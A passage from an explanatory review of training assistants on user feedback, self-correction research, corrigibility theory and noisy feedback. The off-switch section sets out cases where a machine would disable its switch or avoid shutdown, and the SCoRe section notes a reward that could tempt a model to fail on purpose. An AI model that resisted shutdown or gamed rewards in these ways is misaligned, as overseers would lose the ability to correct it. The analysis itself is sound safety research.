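| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, random WildChat sample | 49.3 → 50.7 | 83.9 → 84.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 | 13.7 → 14.0 | 62.5 → 62.4 |

Most scores rose, usually only slightly. IFEval has 541 prompts, so gains of 0.2 to 1.3 points mean the models passed one to seven more prompts. The smallest model had the largest gain, 8.2 points on AlpacaEval, but lost 1.2 points on maths and coding. Ordinary training on the recorded answers halved the model's AlpacaEval score to 18.9, so simply copying those answers does not explain the improvement.

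The last row is the fairest test of raw conversations, since nobody had selected them for feedback. Self-distillation still improved the AlpacaEval and IFEval scores, but by about half as much as with the selected conversations, and the maths and coding score fell by 0.6 points.

### Adapting to one simulated user

The personalisation results look far more impressive. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on a simulated user who wanted concise, casual and beginner-friendly summaries of online posts. A judge preferred the trained model to the original more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions, or about three weight updates, and more than 95% of the time after 200 interactions.

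In another test, the user's preferences switched to detailed and professional writing after 250 interactions, and the model soon reversed what it had learned. This is useful when someone's taste changes or the system has learned the wrong thing, but it also suggests that a colleague who borrows the account for an afternoon might undo the training. Compatible preferences lasted longer. A model that learned three of them in turn over 1,500 interactions kept the earlier ones.

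In the summary task, the same 8-billion-parameter language model simulated the user and judged the results. The setup made learning easy because the simulated user replied to every answer and commented only on style. The judge was instructed to ignore factual correctness, so the win rate cannot show whether the summaries became less accurate.

Real users give feedback less often. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used a model to classify WildChat messages and found that in 26.5% of them, the user tried a request again and included some feedback. At that rate, a user would send about 190 messages to give feedback 50 times, and much of that feedback would concern content rather than style.

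A stored note about the user's preferences might also have worked as well as training. The original model did about as well as the trained one when its prompt described those preferences, though the trained model sometimes did better. The simulated user's preferences fit in one sentence, so the experiment did not test habits that are hard to put into words, which are the main reason to train an adapter.

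Hwang, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization*, tested a system that writes notes about a user's likely preferences, gives each a confidence from 1 to 5, and revises them by comparing notes from several stretches of conversation. The system then trains the model by self-distillation with the notes in the prompt.

One task was to predict which flight a user would prefer from the user's earlier choices. With a 9-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 41.7% without notes or training, 46.8% with notes alone, 74.4% with self-distillation on the raw history and 76.0% with both. Most of the gain came from training, probably because the preferences involved trade-offs that are hard to infer and state. The notes added little accuracy, but they let a user read and correct what the assistant has inferred about her.

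### Rewriting the answer the user complained about

Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI), which Jin and colleagues developed at Meta, differs from self-distillation in that it produces an improved answer. When a user asks for changes, the model rewrites its earlier answer, and RLHI treats the rewrite as better than the original. If the user sent no feedback, the model writes 64 answers and a reward model picks the best and the worst. Both versions use a *persona*, a summary of the user's preferences drawn from their past conversations.

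The system learns from these pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model to them. The ideal policy under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(r/β), so a policy's probabilities imply a reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + a constant

DPO puts this reward into the Bradley-Terry formula, where the constant cancels. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has raised the rewrite's log-probability by 10 and lowered the original's by 10. The reward gap is 0.1 × 20 = 2, so the policy implies an 88% chance that the user prefers the rewrite. A change of 10 is modest for an answer with hundreds of tokens. In RLHI, the persona is part of x, so the same answer can have a high reward for one user and a low reward for another.

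Jin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat messages and tested it on later conversations from 100 users. A model judge compared its answers with ChatGPT's original ones. The Llama model won 32.5% of the time before training and 52.0% after training on answers rewritten in response to user feedback, or 54.9% with a persona in the prompt. Training on answers rewritten without the old answer or the user's complaint still raised the win rate to 46.3%, so the feedback accounts for about 6 of the 19.5 points gained without a persona.

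The version with the reward model raised the AlpacaEval score from 20.9% to 77.9%, but a version whose reward model had no information about the user reached 77.0%. Personas made more difference to how well answers suited the individual, raising the win rate on that measure from 52.7% to 61.0%.

To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, Jin and colleagues kept the users' messages and had Llama write new answers. A user who complained that ChatGPT had left out the statistics may therefore appear to be complaining about a Llama answer that included them. This might be one reason RLHI depended so heavily on filtering. The rewrites improved the win rate by 23.4 points when a reward model removed the bad ones, but by only 2.5 points without filtering.

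### Separating corrections from personal requests

Filtering usually keeps or drops a whole message, but one message can contain several kinds of feedback. Suppose the user asked for a two-sentence reply declining an invitation and got five sentences. She writes: "Two sentences, please. Maybe mention the weather. And where can I get lunch near the office?" Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, propose a method called SLIFT that splits such a message and asks how each part relates to the original request:

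- A *Fix* is something every good answer to the request needs, such as the limit of two sentences.
- A *Spec* is an optional refinement, such as the weather.
- A *Null* gives no reliable lesson about the answer, such as the question about lunch.

SLIFT trains one adapter on the Fixes by self-distillation, with a KL penalty that keeps it close to the model's normal behaviour. A second adapter, trained on the Specs, takes the request and a draft and either leaves the draft alone or suggests a change. SLIFT ignores Nulls. This design should stop one user's remark about the weather from appearing in other users' emails. However, neither adapter receives the user's identity, so SLIFT improves the shared model but cannot store one user's preference for mentioning the weather.

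Li and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 15,000 real examples from WildChat. It gained 3.8 points on IFEval and 2.5 on AlpacaEval. Its win rate against the recorded answers rose by only 1.1 points on new requests from WildChat.

The gains were larger with simulated feedback. On MemoryBench, a test of how well a system learns from past feedback, an 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 49.2 to 55.9, while self-distillation on whole messages reached 49.6. Four memory systems scored below the unmodified model. But they had to apply old feedback to new tasks, which is harder than recalling that someone likes short answers.

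A model that checked the feedback found enough detail to act on in 97.0% of the simulated tasks and 50.4% of the real ones. The good performance with simulated users may be partly due to their unusually clear explanations.

### Switching between ready-made personas

Adapters can also be shared between users. In *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) train one adapter for each common style and use a small classifier, the *router*, to choose between them for each request. They use "persona" to mean a way of answering, such as warm or concise, whereas in RLHI a persona describes a user.

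Each adapter writes answers, and another model criticizes them. The frozen original model, given the criticism and a description of the persona, then acts as the teacher in self-distillation. Answers that need no correction are left out of training. In a separate tutoring experiment, replies from simulated students replaced the criticism.

The system can also mix adapters. For a warm and concise answer, it might weight the warm and concise adapters at 0.75 each and their opposites, impersonal and thorough, at -0.25 each. This mixture beat the warm adapter alone in 89% of comparisons and the concise adapter alone in 72%. But a warm and thorough mixture beat the thorough adapter alone in only 47% of comparisons.

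Shen and colleagues trained on 6,400 requests and tested on 499 others, which they had reworded to state a preference. With a model as judge, the system had a win rate of 61.7% against one that used the same router but described the persona in the prompt, 59.6% against adapters trained without the criticism, and 54.4% against adapters trained to imitate the teacher's corrected answers. The form of training therefore matters less than the criticism.

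This approach avoids training for each new user, and a wrong choice of adapter lasts only until the router chooses again. But the router needs evidence of the preference in the current conversation. If a user never mentions that she likes short answers, the developer would still need memory to supply that evidence.

### Are raw conversations enough?

The results so far suggest that raw conversations contain a usable signal, but that most of the larger gains needed something more, such as filtering, a reward model or simulated feedback. Liu and colleagues found that training on feedback from real chats helped on MT-Bench but not on a harder benchmark.

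The clearest improvement in daily use came from heavily processed data. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a code-completion model for developers at Tencent Cloud. After the assistant suggests code, their system waits until the developer has moved on, then records the code left in that place. Another model cuts this down to a suggestion that someone could check in seconds, and further filters remove faulty code and passwords. Some training examples teach the code-completion model to suggest nothing.

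Over five months, the share of suggestions that developers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The share of all code that came from the assistant also rose, from 35.2% to 38.3%, which suggests that the model was not simply making fewer and safer suggestions. Among users outside the company, acceptance rose from 25.0% to 37.6%. The team also kept improving the processing, so it is hard to tell how much of these gains came from the developers' edits. The writing assistant could learn similarly from the emails its user finally sends.

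The methods differ a good deal in how much real people had to do with the results:

| Result | Source of the feedback | Who or what judged the result |
|---|---|---|
| General training by Kleine Buening and colleagues | Real users | Models and automatic tests |
| Personalisation by Kleine Buening and colleagues | Simulated users | Models |
| Rewrites by Jin and colleagues | Real users | A model, and ten people in a smaller study |
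| SLIFT on WildChat data, by Li and colleagues | Real users | Models and automatic tests |
| Persona adapters by Shen and colleagues | Models and simulated students | A model |
| Code completion by Dong and colleagues | Real developers | Developers, through what they accepted |
| Personal codes by Kirk and colleagues | Real people's ratings | The same people |

The ten people in the RLHI study preferred the model trained on rewrites over the original Llama model 72.6% of the time, but they were judging answers to other people's conversations. The experiment with personal codes was the only one in which people judged whether a system trained on their own feedback suited them better, and it showed the smallest benefit from personalisation.

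Kirk and colleagues also repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The simulated users ranked the four models in almost the same order as people did overall. But even when they could read a participant's actual conversations, they identified that person's favourite only 40.1% of the time, against 25% for guessing. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite 68.8% of the time. Simulated users therefore seem adequate for comparing methods on average, but much less so for showing that a system has learned what one person likes. Newer simulators may do better.

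Scores from model judges can also understate what users contribute. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model compare pairs of revisions in which only one had fixed a planted fault. The model chose the fixed revision 87.7% of the time when it could fix the fault unaided, and 72.2% of the time when it could fix the fault only with feedback. Model judges are thus less reliable on the mistakes where user feedback is most valuable.

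Training mostly preserved general ability. The SLIFT model lost 0.1 points on MMLU-Pro. The persona adapters lost 1.1 points on IFEval in one setting and 1.5 in the other, but neither loss was statistically significant. RLHI raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%, although for that test simulated users pointed out errors that human annotators had already marked in maths solutions. These tests followed fairly short training, so small losses could still add up over months of nightly updates.

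## Getting a system to correct its own mistakes

In most of the methods so far, a person has to notice the mistake. Developers would like the system to detect it first. They call this self-correction, but the term covers three different things. Suppose a user asks the writing assistant for a two-sentence reply to a client, and its first draft has five sentences.

The assistant may reread the request, count the sentences in its draft and cut three of them before the user sees anything, but its next first draft may be just as long.

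The developer may also have trained the assistant to revise well by rewarding second drafts that improve on the first. The assistant may still write five sentences in its first draft, but it now finds and fixes the problem more reliably.

Training can also change the policy so that the mistake does not recur. For example, self-distillation and DPO can use the corrected draft to make two-sentence first drafts more likely. But something has to judge whether the corrected draft is better. If the model is the judge, its misjudgments become training data and can build up over weeks of updates.

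To tell whether an assistant has stopped making a mistake or only repairs it afterward, an evaluator can open a new conversation, without stored notes, and score first and second drafts separately. Good first drafts show that the mistake has stopped. If only the second drafts are good, the assistant is still repairing it.

### When revising does more harm than good

Revision repairs some wrong answers and spoils some right ones. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, calculate its effect as

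change in accuracy = (share wrong × repair rate) - (share right × damage rate)

Suppose 80% of the assistant's answers are right, and revision repairs 30% of the wrong ones and damages 10% of the right ones. Accuracy changes by 0.2 × 0.3 - 0.8 × 0.1 = -0.02, a drop of 2 percentage points, even though the repair rate is three times the damage rate. Revision improves accuracy only if the repair rate is more than four times the damage rate when initial accuracy is 80%, and more than nineteen times when it is 95%.

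*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 became less accurate when they revised their answers without outside information, a process called *intrinsic self-correction*. Each model answered a question, looked for problems in its answer and answered again. On 200 school maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one revision and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5 lost only about a point on such problems, but on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge it fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one revision. The wrong options in those questions often look relevant, so a request to look for problems can lead the model to switch to one of them.

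Earlier studies had reported gains, but some had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. With this help, GPT-4's score on the maths problems rose to 97.5%. Revision cannot lower the score when an answer key is used this way, because the model never revises a right answer. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models' basic problem was judging whether their own reasoning was right.

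"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" also reports that some comparisons had unfairly favoured revision. Revision takes several calls to the model, and those calls could instead produce independent answers for a majority vote. When copies of GPT-3.5 debated a problem, they reached 83.0% accuracy with nine responses, while a vote among nine separate answers reached 88.2%. In other cases, the request to revise included instructions missing from the original request. In a task that involved writing text using 20 to 30 given concepts, revision seemed to raise the share of concepts used from 53.0% to 61.1%. Asking for all the concepts at the start gave 81.8%, and revising then lowered it to 75.1%. A developer whose assistant keeps having to shorten its drafts could therefore first try stating the length limit more clearly in the original request.

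Huang and colleagues limited their conclusion to reasoning. They thought models might judge style and safety better than reasoning, which is encouraging for an assistant that has to check whether a draft is short and plain.

### Training a model to revise

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tried to train a model to correct its own mistakes. They began with Gemini 1.5 Flash, whose accuracy on a set of competition maths problems fell from 52.6% to 41.4% when it revised its answers.

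Plain fine-tuning on corrections barely worked. The researchers paired the model's wrong answers with right ones and trained it to produce the right answer after seeing the wrong one. The trained model gained only 1.8 points between its first and second attempts, for two reasons:

- The pairs contained the original model's mistakes, and the trained model made different ones. As training went on, it got better at correcting the recorded answers and worse at correcting its own.
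- The model learned to give its best answer first and then change little or nothing. When the researchers added pairs in which both answers were right, to discourage needless changes, revision no longer turned any wrong answer into a right one.

Reinforcement learning on on-policy data solves the first problem, because the model practises on its own current mistakes. It does not solve the second. On the training problems, a model that answers correctly and then repeats itself earns as much as one that improves its answer. The method that Kumar and colleagues developed, SCoRe, therefore has two stages:

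1. It rewards only the second attempt, and uses a strong KL penalty to keep first attempts close to those of the original model. Since the first attempts can hardly improve, the model has to earn its reward by revising.
2. It rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the second, equal to α × (second reward - first reward).

A right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer 0. If α is 2, the totals for the two attempts are:

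| First attempt | Second attempt | Rewards | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 0 + 1 | +2 | 3 |
| Right | Right | 1 + 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 + 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 + 0 | -2 | -1 |

The rewards are designed to penalize a model heavily for changing a right answer to a wrong one. However, the table also gives a higher reward for failing first and then succeeding than for succeeding twice, so a model could in principle learn to fail its first attempt on purpose. This does not seem to have happened, since accuracy on first attempts rose from 52.6% to 60.0%.

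The trained model answered 64.4% of the maths problems correctly on its second attempt. Revision now raised accuracy by 4.4 points, whereas before training it had lowered it by 11.2. Most of that improvement came from leaving right answers alone. The share of problems on which revision spoiled a right answer fell from 15.8% to 1.4%, while the share on which it repaired a wrong one rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%. Better repairs mattered more in programming, where the researchers trained Gemini 1.0 Pro. Repairs rose from 7.9% to 15.2% of problems, and the gain between attempts rose from 3.0 to 12.2 points. Removing the first stage of the method cut the gain on the maths problems from 4.4 points to 2.2, and removing the bonus cut it to 2.6.

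Kumar and colleagues trained models for only one round of revision, and they needed an answer key or program tests during training, though not afterwards. Tone has no answer key, so the writing assistant's developer would have to use a reward model, and the assistant would also learn to make revisions that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

A later method rewards a model for admitting its faults. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, worked on mathematical proofs, which often have no final number to check. Before this training, a model that wrote and assessed a proof in one go tended to call it correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. They trained the model to follow each proof with an honest assessment and a score. Slightly simplified, the reward is

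reward = 0.76 × quality of the proof + 0.24 × accuracy of the assessment

A worthless proof that the model calls perfect receives a reward of 0. The same proof with an accurate list of its flaws receives 0.24, and a correct proof that the model recognises as correct receives 1. The model therefore gets more reward for admitting a flaw than for denying it, and the most for fixing it. On difficult olympiad problems, average proof quality rose as the researchers allowed more rounds of revision, up to a total of eight attempts.

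Shao and colleagues also had to train the verifier that supplied these rewards, starting from experts' scores. A verifier rewarded only for giving the right score could invent flaws to justify that score, so another model checked whether the flaws were real.

### Whether the early finding still holds

Many newer models correct themselves in the middle of an answer. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in the reasoning of open-weight models. The models often repaired the errors before finishing, even without special training for long reasoning. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) found that 22% to 35% of self-corrections in the reasoning models it examined began without any obvious error, although some of these doubts concerned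 steps that were right.

Separate rounds of revision also look better than they did in 2023, especially when answers are easy to check. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models and found gains on every benchmark when the models' results were pooled. The largest gains came on logic puzzles in which a model can easily check a solution against a list of conditions. Mistral Large rose from 34.6% to 65.0% on these. Revision made a right answer wrong on at most 2.1% of the puzzles, compared with up to 13% of questions on the other reasoning and knowledge tests. But Claude Haiku 4.5 got worse at a word-clue game in which it replaced its first clue about 99% of the time. Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with a majority vote, so it is unclear whether revising was the best use of the extra computation.

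Some apparent corrections only fix the format of an answer. If a first attempt runs out of space before stating its final number, the grader marks it wrong, and a second attempt that states the number looks like a correction. Chen and colleagues separated these cases from real changes of answer. In five tests of two very large models, accuracy rose by as much as 27.5 points after revision, but there was no net gain among answers that the grader could read both times.

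The most recent evidence comes from Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *SIRIS*, who gave thirteen frontier models 58 problems, three times each. The models had to choose the best of four designs for a computer system, using a simulator into which the researchers had put an error. In half of the problems the error changed which design looked best. Each model then reviewed its choice without learning whether it was right. Four of the models show how much the results varied:

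| Model | Right at first, out of 174 | Repaired | Spoiled | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 153 | 14 | 1 | 166 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89 | 31 | 10 | 110 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89 | 17 | 15 | 91 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 87 | 0 | 1 | 86 |

Across the thirteen models, the review repaired 179 choices and spoiled 50, and only Gemini 3.5 Flash ended up worse. But the review also included an instruction to look for faults in the simulator, and the models could open files they had skipped. GPT-5.6 Sol read the faulty code in 4% of its first attempts and in 80% of conversations by the end, so some of its repairs probably came from reading new information rather than from thinking again.

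Revision now seems to help more often than it hurts, but the difficulty that Huang and colleagues identified remains. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models judged their own answers correctly 70% to 87% of the time and fixed more answers than they spoiled, but they got worse at recognising right answers over successive rounds. *FoE* (2026) reports that reasoning models removed few of their errors through reflection. Many later corrections changed the wording, but the models kept reasoning from the same mistake.

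Strong models may also make fewer easily corrected mistakes. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found that extra correction methods brought only marginal gains to models that already check their work. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), two weaker models corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger one. The paper attributes this to the stronger model's remaining errors being deeper in its reasoning. For the writing assistant, one round of checking against explicit requirements seems sensible, but repeated general requests to improve the draft are harder to justify.

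### What an outside check adds

An assistant that misread a request while drafting may well misread it again while reviewing. An outside check provides information the model did not have and can also limit revision to the answers that need it.

Suppose the assistant whose revisions lowered its accuracy by 2 points now revises only the answers flagged by a check, which catches 90% of its wrong answers and also flags 5% of its right ones. With the same repair and damage rates as before, accuracy changes by 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.3 - 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.1 = +0.05. This is a gain of 5 points, although the assistant is no better at revising.

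A system can check the number of sentences in a draft with a short program. For code, a failed test shows that something is wrong, and the error message may show where. For tone, user feedback is usually the only outside check. The models that Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested repaired more answers when they had user feedback.

The check a system uses to correct itself has to be accurate. Without a simulator, the models that Hwang and colleagues tested chose the right design 20% to 37% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They were right 90% to 100% of the time with an accurate simulator, but 49% to 95% of the time with a faulty one. Several models followed the faulty simulator's recommendation nearly every time.

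### How a robot can detect its own failure

A robot can use its sensors as an outside check. Before each step, it predicts what they should show if the step succeeds, and afterwards it compares the readings with that prediction. When the coffee robot grips an 8 cm wide cup, its fingers should stop 8 cm apart. If they close completely, it has missed the cup. A camera can confirm that the cup is on the desk, and a time limit catches attempts that make no progress. A value function like RECAP's can give an earlier warning, because its prediction drops when an attempt starts to go wrong.

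False alarms limit how useful such a detector is. If 5% of deliveries fail, and the detector catches 90% of the failures but also goes off in 10% of the successes, it gives 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones over 1,000 deliveries. The robot should therefore respond to an alarm with a quick check, such as a second look, before it calls its owner.

These sensors can't detect that the robot has the wrong preference. If it carries a cup over the laptop, the cup still arrives upright and on time, so the robot passes every check. The robot has to notice the owner's reaction or ask her beforehand to find out whether she minds.

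### Acting, asking or leaving the job to the user

Suppose the robot could move some papers to make room for the cup. Moving them is worth 10 if the owner doesn't mind and -20 if she does, and the robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to her not minding. The expected value of moving them is then 0.6 × 10 - 0.4 × 20 = -2. The robot can also defer by leaving the papers for her to deal with, which is worth 0.

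Asking interrupts her, at a cost of 1. If she always answers correctly, the robot moves the papers only when she doesn't mind, so asking is worth 0.6 × 10 - 1, or 5. If she answers wrongly one time in ten, it sometimes leaves papers that it could have moved, and sometimes moves papers that it should have left:

0.6 × 0.9 × 10 - 0.4 × 0.1 × 20 - 1 = 3.6

The best choice depends on how sure the robot is:

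| Probability that she doesn't mind | Act | Ask, if she is always right | Ask, if she errs one time in ten | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | -18.5 | -0.5 | -2.5 | 0 |
| 0.60 | -2.0 | 5.0 | 3.6 | 0 |
| 0.92 | 7.6 | 8.2 | 7.1 | 0 |
| 0.98 | 9.4 | 8.8 | 7.8 | 0 |

If her answers are always right, the robot should ask whenever the probability is between 0.10 and 0.95. If she is wrong one time in ten, the range shrinks to about 0.27 to 0.89. At 0.92, the robot should ask an owner who is always right, but go ahead without asking one who is wrong one time in ten. The table covers only today's papers. An answer that also settles what to do tomorrow is worth more, while the penalty for a tenth question in one morning is probably more than 1.

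All of this assumes that the robot's probability is right. If it calculates 0.98 when the true figure is 0.6, it moves the papers and loses 2 on average, and it never asks the question that would have exposed the error.

### Why an unsure machine has reason to accept correction

The same calculation supports a well-known argument about safety. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a person and a robot both receive the person's reward, but the robot does not initially know what it is. The robot therefore benefits from learning what the person wants, and the person benefits from teaching it.

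In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) add an off switch, so the robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person either allows it or switches the robot off. They prove that if she chooses rationally, waiting is never worse for the robot than its other options. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action might be good or bad, because she blocks the action only when it is bad. In the example with the papers, waiting would be worth 6 if asking carried no penalty, and the best alternative is worth 0. A robot that is certain of its reward has nothing to learn from her decision, and if she might make a mistake, it has a reason to disable the switch.

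The benefit of waiting shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, discusses an assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its user. If the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from -40 to 60, booking at once is worth 10 on average. Waiting for approval is worth 18, because she approves 60% of the time and the booking is then worth 30 on average. If the range is -10 to 90, booking at once is worth 40 and waiting is worth 40.5. Booking at once would then be better if asking reduced the value of waiting by 1. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, note that the original result requires feedback to be free.

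The result also depends on the person's judgment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car carrying an unaccompanied toddler should not offer the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) adds that a robot has to be unsure to the right degree. If it is too sure, it has less reason to obey a user it considers irrational, and if it is too unsure, it asks so often that it is hardly useful.

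### When the machine's model of the user is wrong

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that uncertainty helps only if the machine is unsure about the right things. In his example, a machine can choose a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 - 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or -50.

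In 10% of cases, a programming error turns the minus sign into a plus. The faulty machine calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, both more than 1. It is still unsure about θ and still treats an order to shut down as evidence about θ. But neither value makes the risky action look bad, so no order can change its choice. The loss of 50 occurs in 5% of cases and lowers the average by 2.5. The other 95% can add at most 1.9, so the average is negative whatever the person does.

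A similar error could make the coffee robot treat closeness to the laptop as good. The robot would then take every push as evidence that its owner cares a lot about the distance, and would carry the next cup even closer. The theorem is still valid, but it assumes that the robot's list of possible rewards includes the true one.

Carey's first remedy is to hard-code the machine to obey a shutdown order without weighing it against anything else. The person can then order the safe action and shut the machine down if it disobeys. This gives a reward of 1 in the 90% of cases without the error and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9. But a machine that plans ahead may avoid situations in which the switch works. Rewarding it for shutting down can lead it to shut down unnecessarily. Compensating it for exactly what it would lose by shutting down fails if avoiding the switch brings even a small benefit.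 Carey therefore wants shutdown to depend on as little as possible, such as one small part that engineers have verified, rather than on the whole reward model being correct. On a home robot, a button that cuts power to the motors comes close to this.

Neth gives two more reasons why a machine might not wait. It may not value information, for example because its designers made it give extra weight to the worst outcomes, including being misled by evidence. It may also misunderstand the answer. In the hotel example with a range of -10 to 90, confusing yes and no just over 1% of the time is enough to make booking at once the better choice.

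Waiting can be the wrong policy even when the user is rational and the machine understands her perfectly. Garber and colleagues describe an assistant that has written code to delete some files. The user knows whether her operating system is old or new, the assistant knows which system the code suits, and all four combinations are equally likely. Code for the old system is worth 3 on that system and -1 on the new one. Code for the new system is worth 5 on that system and -5 on the old one.

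If the assistant always asks, the user can't see which code it has, so she does best to approve only when her system is new, for an average of (5 - 1) / 4, or 1. If the assistant runs old-system code without asking and asks only about new-system code, the average is (3 - 1 + 5) / 4, or 1.75. But if it can tell her which code it has, she can approve only the matching cases, for an average of (3 + 5) / 4, or 2. An assistant that asks for permission should therefore tell the user what it knows about the action.

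*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives deference its own value rather than deriving it from the machine's uncertainty about the user. The paper also proves that accepting correction and benefiting the user are logically independent. For example, a robot could stop whenever its owner tells it to and still start every delivery by moving toward the laptop.

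## Handling feedback that is mistaken, polite or uninformed

A system that accepts correction will also accept wrong corrections. The coffee robot's owner may tap the wrong picture when comparing two paths. The writing assistant's user may thank it for a bad summary out of politeness, or because she hasn't read the original and can't tell that the main point is missing. None of these people mean to mislead, but their reactions enter the training data like any others. The harm depends largely on whether the errors are random or lean in one direction.

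### Random errors and biased errors

Suppose the detour's true reward is 2 higher than the straight path's, so the owner prefers it 88% of the time. If one answer in five comes out backwards because her finger slips, the robot sees her choose the detour 0.88 × 0.8 + 0.12 × 0.2 = 73% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula turns 73% into a reward gap of about 1. *ROPO* (2024) gives the general rule:

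observed preference = true preference + (1 - 2 × true preference) × error rate

At any error rate below 50%, the robot still learns that she prefers the detour, but it needs more answers to be sure. The majority of five answers favours the detour 99% of the time without slips and 87% of the time with them. With slips, the robot can also hardly tell a strong preference from a moderate one, because a true gap of 4 comes out as 1.3 and no gap can come out above 1.4.

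Biased errors favour one side. Suppose the assistant's user accepts 90% of its successes but also thanks it for 40% of its failures, and the assistant learns from every attempt she accepts. The share of failures among its lessons then depends on how good it already is:

| Success rate | Successes accepted, per 100 attempts | Failures accepted, per 100 attempts | Share of lessons that are failures |
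|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 72 | 8 | 10% |
| 60% | 54 | 16 | 23% |
| 40% | 36 | 24 | 40% |
| 20% | 18 | 32 | 64% |
| 10% | 9 | 36 | 80% |

Collecting more data doesn't change these shares.

The problem can worsen from night to night, but it doesn't have to. When the assistant succeeds at 40% of its attempts, 60% of the attempts it learns from are successes, so a model that copied them exactly would improve. But if the assistant learns from only two attempts a night, both will be failures about 16% of the time. Failures may also be easier to copy, since giving up takes less skill than finishing. If a bad night lowers the success rate to 20%, nearly two thirds of the attempts it learns from next will be failures, which can lower the rate again even as the user keeps saying thank you.

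*Rate or Fate?* (2026) measures how far a judge's decisions are from random guessing using J, the share of successes the judge accepts minus the share of failures it accepts. The polite user, who accepts 90% of successes and 40% of failures, has a J of 0.5. A perfect judge has a J of 1 and a coin toss has a J of 0. According to theory summarised in *Checking the Checkers* (2026), when J is positive, random errors slow learning to a speed proportional to J. When J is negative, meaning that failures are accepted more often than successes, training collapses.

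Even a slight bias can matter if many people share it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers raters whose condition while judging leads them to choose one kind of answer 53% of the time instead of 50%. The reward model then gives that kind of answer an extra 0.12 in reward, and training the policy on this reward can make the bias more visible in its answers.

### How much random error training can absorb

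Most measurements of the effect of mistaken feedback come from maths and programming, where researchers know the right reward and can reverse it on purpose. *Checking the Checkers* collects several, whose results vary widely. With rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a maths test, compared with 75.9% when all rewards were correct. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed. In code generation, accepting wrong answers did more harm than rejecting right ones, even at the same J (the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted).

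Better training algorithms may not make up for noisy data. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested five improved algorithms with 50% noise, and none did better than the ordinary one.

These experiments provide little evidence about polite users. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), for example, draws new errors each time the model encounters a problem, and notes that this does not represent a judge with persistent blind spots. A user who always thanks the assistant for trying, even when it fails, is that kind of judge.

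People's comparisons can also be wrong more often than random choices would be. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) found that people's choices contradicted the task's true reward 55% of the time in one dataset for a simulated robot hand and 60% in another. Random mistakes can't push the rate much above 50%, so these people were probably judging something other than what the reward measured.

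### Noise in real conversations

Liu and colleagues (EMNLP 2025) tested whether complaints in real chats make good training data. For conversations in which a user had complained, they had GPT-4o-mini write a better answer from either the original request alone or the request and the complaint. They then trained two 7-billion-parameter models on 20,000 of these answers per condition. For comparison, they also trained on new answers to randomly chosen requests.

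The table shows the results with WildChat data. MT-Bench has 80 short questions written by people, while WildBench uses longer and harder requests from real users. The two benchmarks use different scales.

| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
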